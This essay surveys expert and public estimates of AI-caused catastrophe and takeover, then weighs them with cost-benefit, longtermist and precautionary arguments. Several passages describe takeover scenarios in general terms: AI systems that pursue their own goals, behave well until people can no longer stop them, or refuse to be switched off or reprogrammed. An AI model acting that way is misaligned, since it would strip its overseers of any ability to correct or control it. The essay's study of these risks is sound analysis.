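The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the most informative recent figures from a group. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its standing panel of experts how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. It was 10% if progress is rapid and AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

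In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting short-term events, spent months debating threats to humanity. The two groups still disagreed widely at the end. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the methods of the 2023 survey, which drew 2,778 responses. The most worried group in the table below consists of 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk who answered a questionnaire in February 2026, before a private summit.

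Some people have given much higher figures. Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, began a lecture series in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. In an interview published a week later by Patel (2026) as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

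In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes how his post spread around the world. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% for human extinction and called that "ridiculously high". *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. His own impression is "more than 50%", but he would give 10% if he were advising governments, to allow for colleagues who worry less.

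| Date | Who answered | Outcome | Time span | Estimate (medians for groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Tournament participants | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2% |
| 2022 | Tournament participants | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.4% |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 100 years, or no limit | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
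| April 2024 | Hinton | "The existential threat" | None given | Over 50% |
| 2025 or earlier | Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | 10% |
| February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | By 2100 | 25% |
| May–June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
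| September 2026 | Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Ten years | Over 10% |
| September 2026 | Nanda | AI leads to human extinction | None given | At least 10% |
| November 2026 | Christiano | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | Christiano | AI takeover, if development continues as fast as possible | Three years | About 50% |

### What a 10% is 10% of

Only Christiano's figures are about takeover itself. He uses the word to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The institute's panel was estimating deaths, so its figure would include a pandemic that terrorists designed with an AI's help but not a bloodless takeover. Most catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity would also fall well short of extinction. In 2022, the AI experts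 thought extinction was only a quarter as likely as a catastrophe of that size.

The question for the 59 safety leaders didn't mention AI, so their answers could also cover other causes, such as nuclear war. The panel's experts attribute about a third of this century's catastrophic risk to such causes even if AI progresses rapidly, and about 70% if it progresses slowly. The safety leaders also differed in what they meant by "disempowerment". One excluded any future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as we know them were gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and said this might not make the future bad. On Ord's definition, such an outcome might not be an existential catastrophe.

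The time span matters just as much. A steady 10% risk each year gives a 27% risk over three years, while a 50% risk over three years would require about 21% a year. Christiano's two figures are still consistent, because the 50% assumes development at full speed and he expects much of the danger to come after the first year.

Hubinger and Christiano both give 10%, but Hubinger's figure covers ten years and is for everyone dying. Ryan Greenblatt's rough guess was that a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction. If that is right, and if takeover is the only way AI would kill everyone, a 10% chance of extinction implies a 40% chance of takeover over the ten years, or about 5% a year. That is within a factor of about two of Christiano's figure.

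Estimates of the risk can depend heavily on how fast AI is assumed to progress. The panel's median expert thinks a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely if progress is rapid than if it is slow (10% against 2%), and a catastrophe by 2030 about twelve times as likely (1% against 0.08%). If these two scenarios were the only possibilities and equally likely, the overall figure for 2100 would be 6%. The panel answered before the July break-ins and the autumn's run of mathematical results. An expert who now thinks rapid progress is more likely should raise their overall estimate for 2100 towards 10%, even if they have learned nothing new about how dangerous rapid progress would be.

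Much of the disagreement between individuals is about this condition as well. Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Constantin says METR's findings influenced him, as did hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discuss whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not, and Erdil gives it about 20%. Even if they agreed on how dangerous such an explosion would be, Kokotajlo's estimate of the risk from it would be at least two and a half times Erdil's.

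### Who gets asked

The median answer among attendees of the summit on existential risk was 25%. This is no guide to what AI researchers in general think, because most people who attend such a summit have already decided that the risk is worth devoting their careers to. Even the attendees disagreed widely, with answers ranging from 5% to 95% and nine of the 59 giving 70% or more.

Selection bias is worse for individual estimates, because they usually get attention for being alarming. Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine AI experts. Articles like that seldom include a researcher who thinks the risk is 0.1%, and Huang's estimate of 0% made the news largely because he runs Nvidia.

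Superforecasters have the opposite limitation. They may rely too much on the recent past when something new is coming, because they earned their reputation on questions about elections, wars and prices, where the past is usually a good guide. Still, in the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. Forecasters disagreed more about whether such warnings would lead to protective measures before something killed a tenth of humanity.

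The 2023 survey reached more AI researchers who don't specialise in safety than any earlier survey, but it has also attracted the most criticism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them took the viewpoint of an "AI-doomer", and he objected that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did respond but later regretted it, because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face suspected that junior researchers were more likely to answer because they get less email.

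Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. Katja Grace, who led the survey, has replied in detail. Her team wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading venues and described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. The team offered respondents $50 each so that people without strong opinions would also have a reason to answer. About 15% responded, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment didn't require respondents to assume superhuman machines, and their medians were still 5% or 10%.

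Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median was also 5%, so campaigners can't have produced the result by answering in large numbers. But this makes Dietterich's last objection stronger. If people who can't remember ever thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else, the median doesn't owe much to their expertise. (People who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers, so more thought doesn't seem to make the worry go away either.)

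Without claiming that the forecasts are reliable, Grace rightly argues that they refute the common assumption that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction. Whichever version of the question they saw, at least 38% of respondents gave a 10% chance or more, and only a very strange kind of bias could produce that result in a field where nobody was worried.

### Asking about worries instead of probabilities

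In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London analysed 4,260 survey responses from June and July 2024. They did not ask researchers for any forecast about catastrophe, but they did ask, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers to this open question named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Overall, 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

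Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents this as a correction to the headlines. Karanam sorted most of the answers by hand and argues that they are useful for showing how researchers see the risks today, not for predicting anything.

This result counts against any claim that the field is preoccupied with extinction. But it doesn't contradict the 2023 survey, because a person's greatest worry need not be the worst thing they think possible. Someone can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction this century, and support precautions against it, but worry more about misinformation because it is happening now.

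The 3.4% also depends on how the team defined its categories. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, 2.0% superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1.0% human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these add up to 10.4%, almost the same as the leading category. That total is an upper limit, because one answer could fall into up to three categories and some answers on control were about fairly ordinary failures.

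O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. AI Impacts, in turn, puts the London survey's response rate at 4%, though O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both figures can be right, because about 7.6% of the people invited started the survey and about 4% ended up in the final data. Either way, the 2023 survey had a higher response rate, but most people invited to either survey didn't respond, and they may think differently from those who did.

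*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Their views on policy can't be converted into a probability of takeover. One researcher might put the risk at 2% and want a slowdown because they consider that too high, while another might put it at 20% and oppose a slowdown because rivals would carry on. How well the survey represents the field also depends on who answered and what options they were given.

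### The effect of wording

The three versions of the 2023 question were randomly assigned to different respondents, so differences between the answers are probably due to the wording. When asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, respondents gave a median of 5%. When asked how likely human *inability to control* advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, they gave a median of 10%. These medians can't both be right, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome. Tversky and Kahneman found the same mistake among forecasters, who gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in US-Soviet relations than to a break in relations alone.

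The researchers' answers about timing had a similar problem. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it gave the same chance of all *occupations* being fully automatable only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close, but they are 69 years apart.

The format of an answer can matter even more. In research connected with the 2022 tournament, one group of respondents saw examples of low probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of extinction were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI Impacts replies that this has happened only once, and that someone who really meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. This is a good reply for the 2023 survey, in which so many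 people gave 10% or more. But nobody knows which format is more accurate, and it would be wise to use both.

Members of the public show the same inconsistency. SmarterArticles cites a YouGov poll from October 2025 in which 53% of American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for a number, they gave only a 35% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The samples were different, but the gap is more probably because "somewhat likely" has no fixed meaning. Experts use vague words too. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Readers could have taken that to mean 1% or 40% until Christiano gave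 a number in November.

### What can the number mean without a track record?

Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain by taking a few hundred days with that forecast and counting how many were wet. This check is impossible for takeover, because it has never happened, and if it did, there might be nobody left in a position to check the estimates. Christiano's 10% is therefore a degree of belief, roughly the odds at which he would consider a bet on takeover fair if he could collect his winnings.

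Waiting does little to show which estimate is right, either. Suppose one person puts the chance of takeover next year at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, and you trust them equally. The first gives a year without a takeover a 90% chance and the second gives it 99.9%, so such a year favours the second person, but only by about 53 to 47. After five such years, with the same forecasts each year, the odds would be about 63 to 37. People who say that the doomsayers have been wrong every year so far do have evidence, but it is very weak against a forecast of 10% a year, and weaker still against one of 1%.

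Forecasters have track records on nearer-term questions about AI. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave about 9%. Christiano gave about 8% in a public exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gave at least 16%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, admits that progress has been faster than even people who expected fast progress had predicted.

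This is a reason to give more weight to the panel's rapid scenario, and so to its higher figure, but not to trust Yudkowsky about everything else. Success at predicting how quickly AI will learn mathematics doesn't establish skill at predicting whether a highly capable AI would try to take power. There is also no agreed way to reason about the second question. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about what is likely to happen when AI systems design their own successors. Until they have them, two experts can reason competently from the same evidence and arrive at 1% and 50%.

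Even so, giving a number can be better than refusing to. A company that trains a more capable model is acting on some view of the risk, even if nobody has written it down. Once people write down their estimates, others can ask whether the estimates are consistent with each other, what they assume, and which assumption affects them most. Nobody can do that with a phrase like "very unlikely". The second decimal place of a p(doom) means nothing, and often the first digit doesn't mean much. But people who estimate one in a million and people who estimate one in ten really do disagree, and there should be reasons for the difference.

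### How to get better estimates

Researchers could improve the surveys with some simple changes. They could ask about takeover itself, using a definition like Christiano's, and keep it separate from mass death and from misuse by people. They could also survey the same people each year, ask questions in two formats, and always state whether the answer assumes that developers slow down. Dietterich wants research that carefully assesses each risk instead of polls about how much to worry. That research would also improve the polls, because respondents could base their answers on it.

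In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions about AI that guests expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that opposing sides on existential risk seldom disagree about present facts or values. For instance, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and describe today's technology in much the same way, but LeCun expects gradual progress in which people develop countermeasures as problems appear, while Yampolskiy expects a failure that leaves no second chance. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and what they say in public may not be what convinced them. Still, if the disagreement is mostly about causes and forecasts, evidence should be able to reduce it.

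Discussion between experts hasn't reduced their disagreement much so far. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which opposing experts worked together for months and barely moved towards each other. One reason may be that people rarely say beforehand what would change their minds. A forecaster can do this by choosing an event that could be observed soon and giving two further estimates, one assuming it happens and one assuming it doesn't. The average of the two, weighted by how likely the event is, has to equal the original estimate.

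Suppose, for example, that a forecaster puts the chance of an eventual takeover at 10%. Nobody has yet observed an AI system make a sustained bid for power, but the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of seeing one by the end of 2027 and would raise the estimate to 30% after seeing it. The estimate without such a bid must then be 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. By 2028, the forecaster will have to either triple the original estimate or halve it. A sceptic who puts the chance at 0.1% and does the same exercise would have to name something that could happen in the next year or two and would make takeover look much more likely, or admit that nothing could.

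## Why should an unlikely takeover still be taken seriously?

Suppose the sceptics are right and the chance of a takeover is only 0.1%. Suppose too that half of all takeovers would kill everyone and the rest nobody. There would then be a 0.05% chance that all of the roughly 8.3 billion people now alive would die. Multiplying those deaths by their probability gives an expected loss of about 4 million lives. Road crashes in the United States kill about 41,000 people a year, so they would take about a century to kill that many. The estimate leaves out any harm from takeovers that everyone survives.

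In this example either everyone dies or, far more likely, no one does, so 4 million is not a prediction of the death toll. Multiplying the number of deaths by their probability gives a harm less weight the less likely it is, without ignoring it entirely because someone considers it unlikely.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) treats it as a basic rule of safety that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can ignore it. He adds that the burden of proof shifts when one mistake would be much worse than the other. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to dismiss takeover has to show that it is extremely improbable, while someone who wants it investigated has much less to prove.

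Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the species. This limit needs more support than the rule about when to take a danger seriously, because how much danger to accept also depends on what people would get in return.

### The people alive now

For each person, a 0.05% risk is a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying. The average American runs more than twice that risk on the roads every ten years, and most Americans still drive. So a large expected loss doesn't by itself prove that a risk is unacceptable.

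Governments have a standard way of weighing small risks of death against other things people want. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use it to decide, for example, whether a safer road junction is worth building.

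In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply cost-benefit analysis to a ten-year, $400 billion American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They assume the programme would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive. The benefits therefore exceed the cost even if those to foreigners and future generations are ignored. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, including a cut of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over 20 times the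 cost.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. That is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. The calculation is also a poor guide to how much safety a dollar spent on AI would buy, because most of the money would go on defence against disease and at most $10 billion on AI. It does show that risks of this size are worth taking seriously by ordinary accounting. At the same $7 million a life, the 0.05% risk of extinction in the opening example costs Americans alone about $1.2 trillion before discounting.

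### People who might live later

Longtermists, who think improving the very long-run future is a moral priority, would say this leaves out most of the loss. In his 2013 paper on existential risk, Nick Bostrom supposed that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time. That makes 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. That is far more than the 4 million above, even though the change in risk is much smaller.

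Toby Ord also gives great weight to future people in *The Precipice*, but he offers reasons to avoid extinction that don't depend on them. Extinction would destroy what earlier generations built and handed on. Carelessly risking it would be imprudent of humanity, much as carelessly risking one's life is imprudent of a person. If there is no other intelligent life, extinction might also leave the universe with nobody who can tell right from wrong.

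Shulman and Thornley think a democracy cannot base policy on the argument from future lives, because the argument demands sacrifices that voters would reject. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never leave, even if this reduces the risk only very slightly.

David Thorstad objects to the arithmetic instead. Let *v* be the value of one century of human civilisation, and suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then

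*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20%, for example, the future is worth four centuries. Removing this century's risk completely would raise that to five, a gain of exactly one century. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk gains *f* × *v*, however large or small *r* is, because the people saved still face the risk in later centuries. Bostrom's billion years are hard to reach, because even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires an average risk below about 2 in a million per century.

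The future can still have astronomical value if the risk is high now and then falls to almost nothing for a very long time. Ord and others expect a "time of perils" like this to end if humanity acts wisely, and takeover is plausibly a danger that people face only once. People often reply to Thorstad that even a small chance of such a safe future keeps the expected value enormous. He answers that a strong and surprising claim needs evidence before people assign it even a small probability.

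Thorstad's argument is a good reason not to rely on the figure of 10<sup>16</sup> lives, but it doesn't reduce the 4 million expected deaths, since those people already exist. Even on his assumptions, if later generations matter at all, preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise be certain this century would be worth much more than the lives of the people now alive.

### Growth against extinction

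Developers of advanced AI also expect it to do a great deal of good. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting in return. In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. From official values of life, he calculates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. It is then worth running the AI as long as

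growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction > value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption

The left side is 10 and the right side starts at 6, so the AI should run at first. But as people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so the right side rises. How quickly it rises depends on γ, a measure of risk aversion based on how fast extra consumption loses value.

If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the left side falls to 5 and society should never run the AI.

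A second model treats extinction as a single gamble taken when society adopts the AI. It gives these limits on the risk worth accepting:

| What AI delivers if all goes well | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth instead of 2% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption, immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and death rates halved | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, consumption can only make a life so good, so people would accept little extra risk even for infinite wealth. The model puts no such limit on the value of longer lives. If AI raised life expectancy from 100 years to 200, people would accept a much bigger risk, because they would be trading a chance of death now for fewer deaths later. This is the strongest economic argument for going ahead, and longer lives are what the drug company with the ambitious AI system hopes to achieve.

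Every limit in the table is far above 0.05%. If the sceptics' figure is correct, and humanity must choose once and for all between this gamble and ordinary growth, the gamble is the better choice in Jones's model. This conflicts with the view that a small risk of extinction is always decisive. But people seldom have only those two options. Jones notes that it may be best to delay using the AI until safety work has reduced the risk. Tom Houlden's extension of the paper, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, allows for growth without advanced AI and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many people think extinction is worse.

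### What a cautious planner would pay

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) finds much lower limits on the acceptable chance of extinction. It models a benevolent planner who chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and an AI takeover, which brings growth of 30% a year if the AI shares human goals and immediate extinction if it doesn't. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts the takeover only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. The limit falls to about 1 in 87,000 with a risk aversion of 2 and rises to about 45% with a risk aversion of 1.

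The difference between 0.28% and Jones's figures comes mostly from the assumed value of a year of life. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life is no better than death. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, while Jones uses six times. Using Jones's value in their calculation and changing nothing else raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%, so 0.28% is not a reliable guide to how much risk people would accept.

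The model also assumes that very fast growth requires machines to take over, because human decision-makers would slow it down. That may be true of growth of 30% a year, but if AI under human control could deliver 10%, or cure most cancers, we could get much of the benefit without risking a takeover.

The results on paying for safety depend less on the assumed value of life. Even the planner with a risk aversion of 1, who would accept a 45% chance of extinction if there were no alternative, would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance. The planner would give up so much because that world would soon be very rich. At 30% growth, consumption multiplies by eight in about seven years, so giving up seven-eighths of it is much like waiting seven years for the boom.

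In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. In his main case, he assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation places no value on future generations. Giving some weight to one further generation the size of the present one raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP a year.

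Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in a third.

In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is zero if the risk of extinction is 0.1% and the other assumptions of the main case stay the same, because even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.05% can therefore accept the model and still oppose a large safety budget. To change this conclusion, one would have to show that some precautions are much cheaper or more effective than Jones assumes, that future people count, or that the sceptic's estimate is too low.

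### When the estimate is wrong

A very low estimate is more likely to be wrong than it looks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability of disaster *if the calculation is sound*. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the soundness of the argument. The full probability is

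P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of takeover at one in a million. It has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is one in a thousand. Then

P(*X*) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the original estimate. About ten of those eleven come from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so further work on the original calculation would hardly change the total unless it also made a flaw less likely.

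A 1% chance of serious error is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors in about 11% of a sample of statistical results from two leading journals. Even experts with every reason to be careful can overlook something basic. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb that exploded with about two and a half times the force they had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute usefully to the reaction.

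Some risk estimates are so low that the chance of an error in the estimate matters much more than the estimate itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist's spoken estimate that the chance of a particle collider destroying Earth was below 10<sup>−40</sup>. The collider may well have been safe, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. Price gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Before the accident, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before retiring the fleet.

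An argument that AI will almost certainly never take over has to rely on predictions about machines that don't exist yet and the people who will supervise them, whereas physicists can at least rely on well-tested theories. A 20% chance that such an argument has a serious flaw seems more realistic, and with the other numbers unchanged, it gives a risk of about 200 in a million. The earlier five-checkpoint example had the same weakness, because the risk was tiny only if no single mistake could disable all five.

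When an estimate of the risk is already close to zero, almost any correction raises it. Similarly, somebody who is 99.9% sure of a takeover should become less sure after allowing for mistakes. Ord and colleagues agree that an error in a middling estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Allowing for mistakes makes hardly any difference to an estimate of 10%.

The one-in-a-thousand figure, which accounts for nearly all of the final answer, is a more serious difficulty. It is supposed to be the risk if the reassuring argument fails, but we have no way to calculate it. A sceptic could say that takeover would still be a one-in-a-billion event, which would leave the total at about one in a million. But the sceptic then needs a second reason for confidence that doesn't fail along with the first. Ord and colleagues recommend looking for independent arguments of this kind, which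 reduce the danger from any single mistake.

### No second attempt

People have made most technologies safe by learning from failures. After the *Challenger* accident, NASA grounded its shuttles for more than two and a half years and redesigned the part that had leaked. Seven people had died, but those who needed to learn from the accident were still in charge of the programme. Price notes that novel risks don't allow this kind of trial and error. After a takeover, people might understand what they had done wrong but be unable to correct it. Growiec and Prettner conclude that developers must solve the problem on the first critical try, because a system that had gained control would not let people switch it off or reprogram it.

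Economists have known since the 1970s that when a choice can't be undone, waiting to learn more has a value of its own. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new AI system would take over if its developer released it. Three years of research would reveal whether the system would do this, but the delay would reduce its benefits by 5%. Waiting is then better if a takeover would do more than about five times as much harm as the system would otherwise do good. Almost any permanent takeover that ruined humanity's prospects would meet that condition. But if people could quickly reverse a takeover, the loss might be much smaller, and the developer could reasonably release the system and see what happened.

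This argument depends on learning something during the wait. If three years of research would reveal nothing, the delay does only harm, and that harm is also irreversible for people who die of a disease the system would have cured. Some lessons also come only from using real systems. Developers learned more about the dispositions of AI agents from the break-ins of July 2026, which did not lead to a takeover, than from years of staged experiments.

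Small failures may warn people about a careless system, but not about one that behaves well until people can no longer stop it. Nobody can tell beforehand which takeovers would be reversible, so a developer can't count on a second attempt.

### Precaution without probabilities

All the reasoning so far uses probabilities, and some people think none of the available estimates are worth using. The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. Broadly, it holds that when an action could do serious harm, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent that harm. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that this is already a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI that might cause extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about exactly what the principle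 requires.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a well-known critic of the stronger forms of the precautionary principle. He points out that precautions have dangers too, so a rule against every action that might do serious harm would also forbid many precautions. In the 2000s he proposed a narrower principle, under which regulators should take special measures against a worst case that would be catastrophic, even if they can't say how probable it is. They should still consider what the measures cost and what new risks they create. Where probabilities are unavailable, Sunstein thinks it can make sense to follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

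The main criticism of maximin is that it ignores everything except the worst case. The economist John Harsanyi observed that a person who always followed it could never cross a street, since a car might hit them. Maximin also gives no clear advice when every option could end in catastrophe. For example, advanced AI might take over, but without it, humanity might not find a vaccine in time to stop a terrible pandemic.

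The philosopher John Rawls, who made the maximin rule famous, thought it reasonable only under special conditions, including that people care little about gains above the minimum they can secure. This condition doesn't fit AI very well, because people would care a great deal about a cure for most diseases. Sunstein's principle therefore makes a much better case for precautions that preserve most of the benefits, such as keeping the power to overrule a system, than for never building advanced AI. People who have even a rough range of probabilities, such as 0.1% to 10%, don't need maximin, because they can work out the expected loss at both ends.

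### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion in a 2009 paper on climate change, while still using probabilities. His argument concerns the tail of a probability distribution, the part that covers rare and extreme outcomes. A tail is thin if disasters become less likely much faster than they become worse, and fat if they don't.

Suppose each disaster on a list is twice as bad as the one before. If each is also ten times less likely, it adds only a fifth as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total soon levels off. If each is instead half as likely, every disaster adds the same amount, so the rare ones at the end of the list matter as much as the ordinary ones at the beginning, and the total keeps growing for as long as the list continues.

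Weitzman argued that ignorance itself fattens the tails of a probability distribution, where the extreme outcomes lie. Scientists need plenty of data to rule out extreme outcomes with confidence. Without it, they have to allow that their model of the world may be wrong, and so give some probability to outcomes that the model would exclude. He proved that, under certain assumptions about how badly people would suffer as their consumption fell towards zero, society should give up an unlimited amount to insure against the worst cases.

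William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that Weitzman's result is infinite only if the tail is fat enough and harm grows without limit as people approach destitution. Acting on the result would also mean sacrificing almost everything to avoid a minute chance of disaster, which is a problem for any theory that takes extremely small probabilities at face value. Weitzman accepted that nobody should act on a literal infinity.

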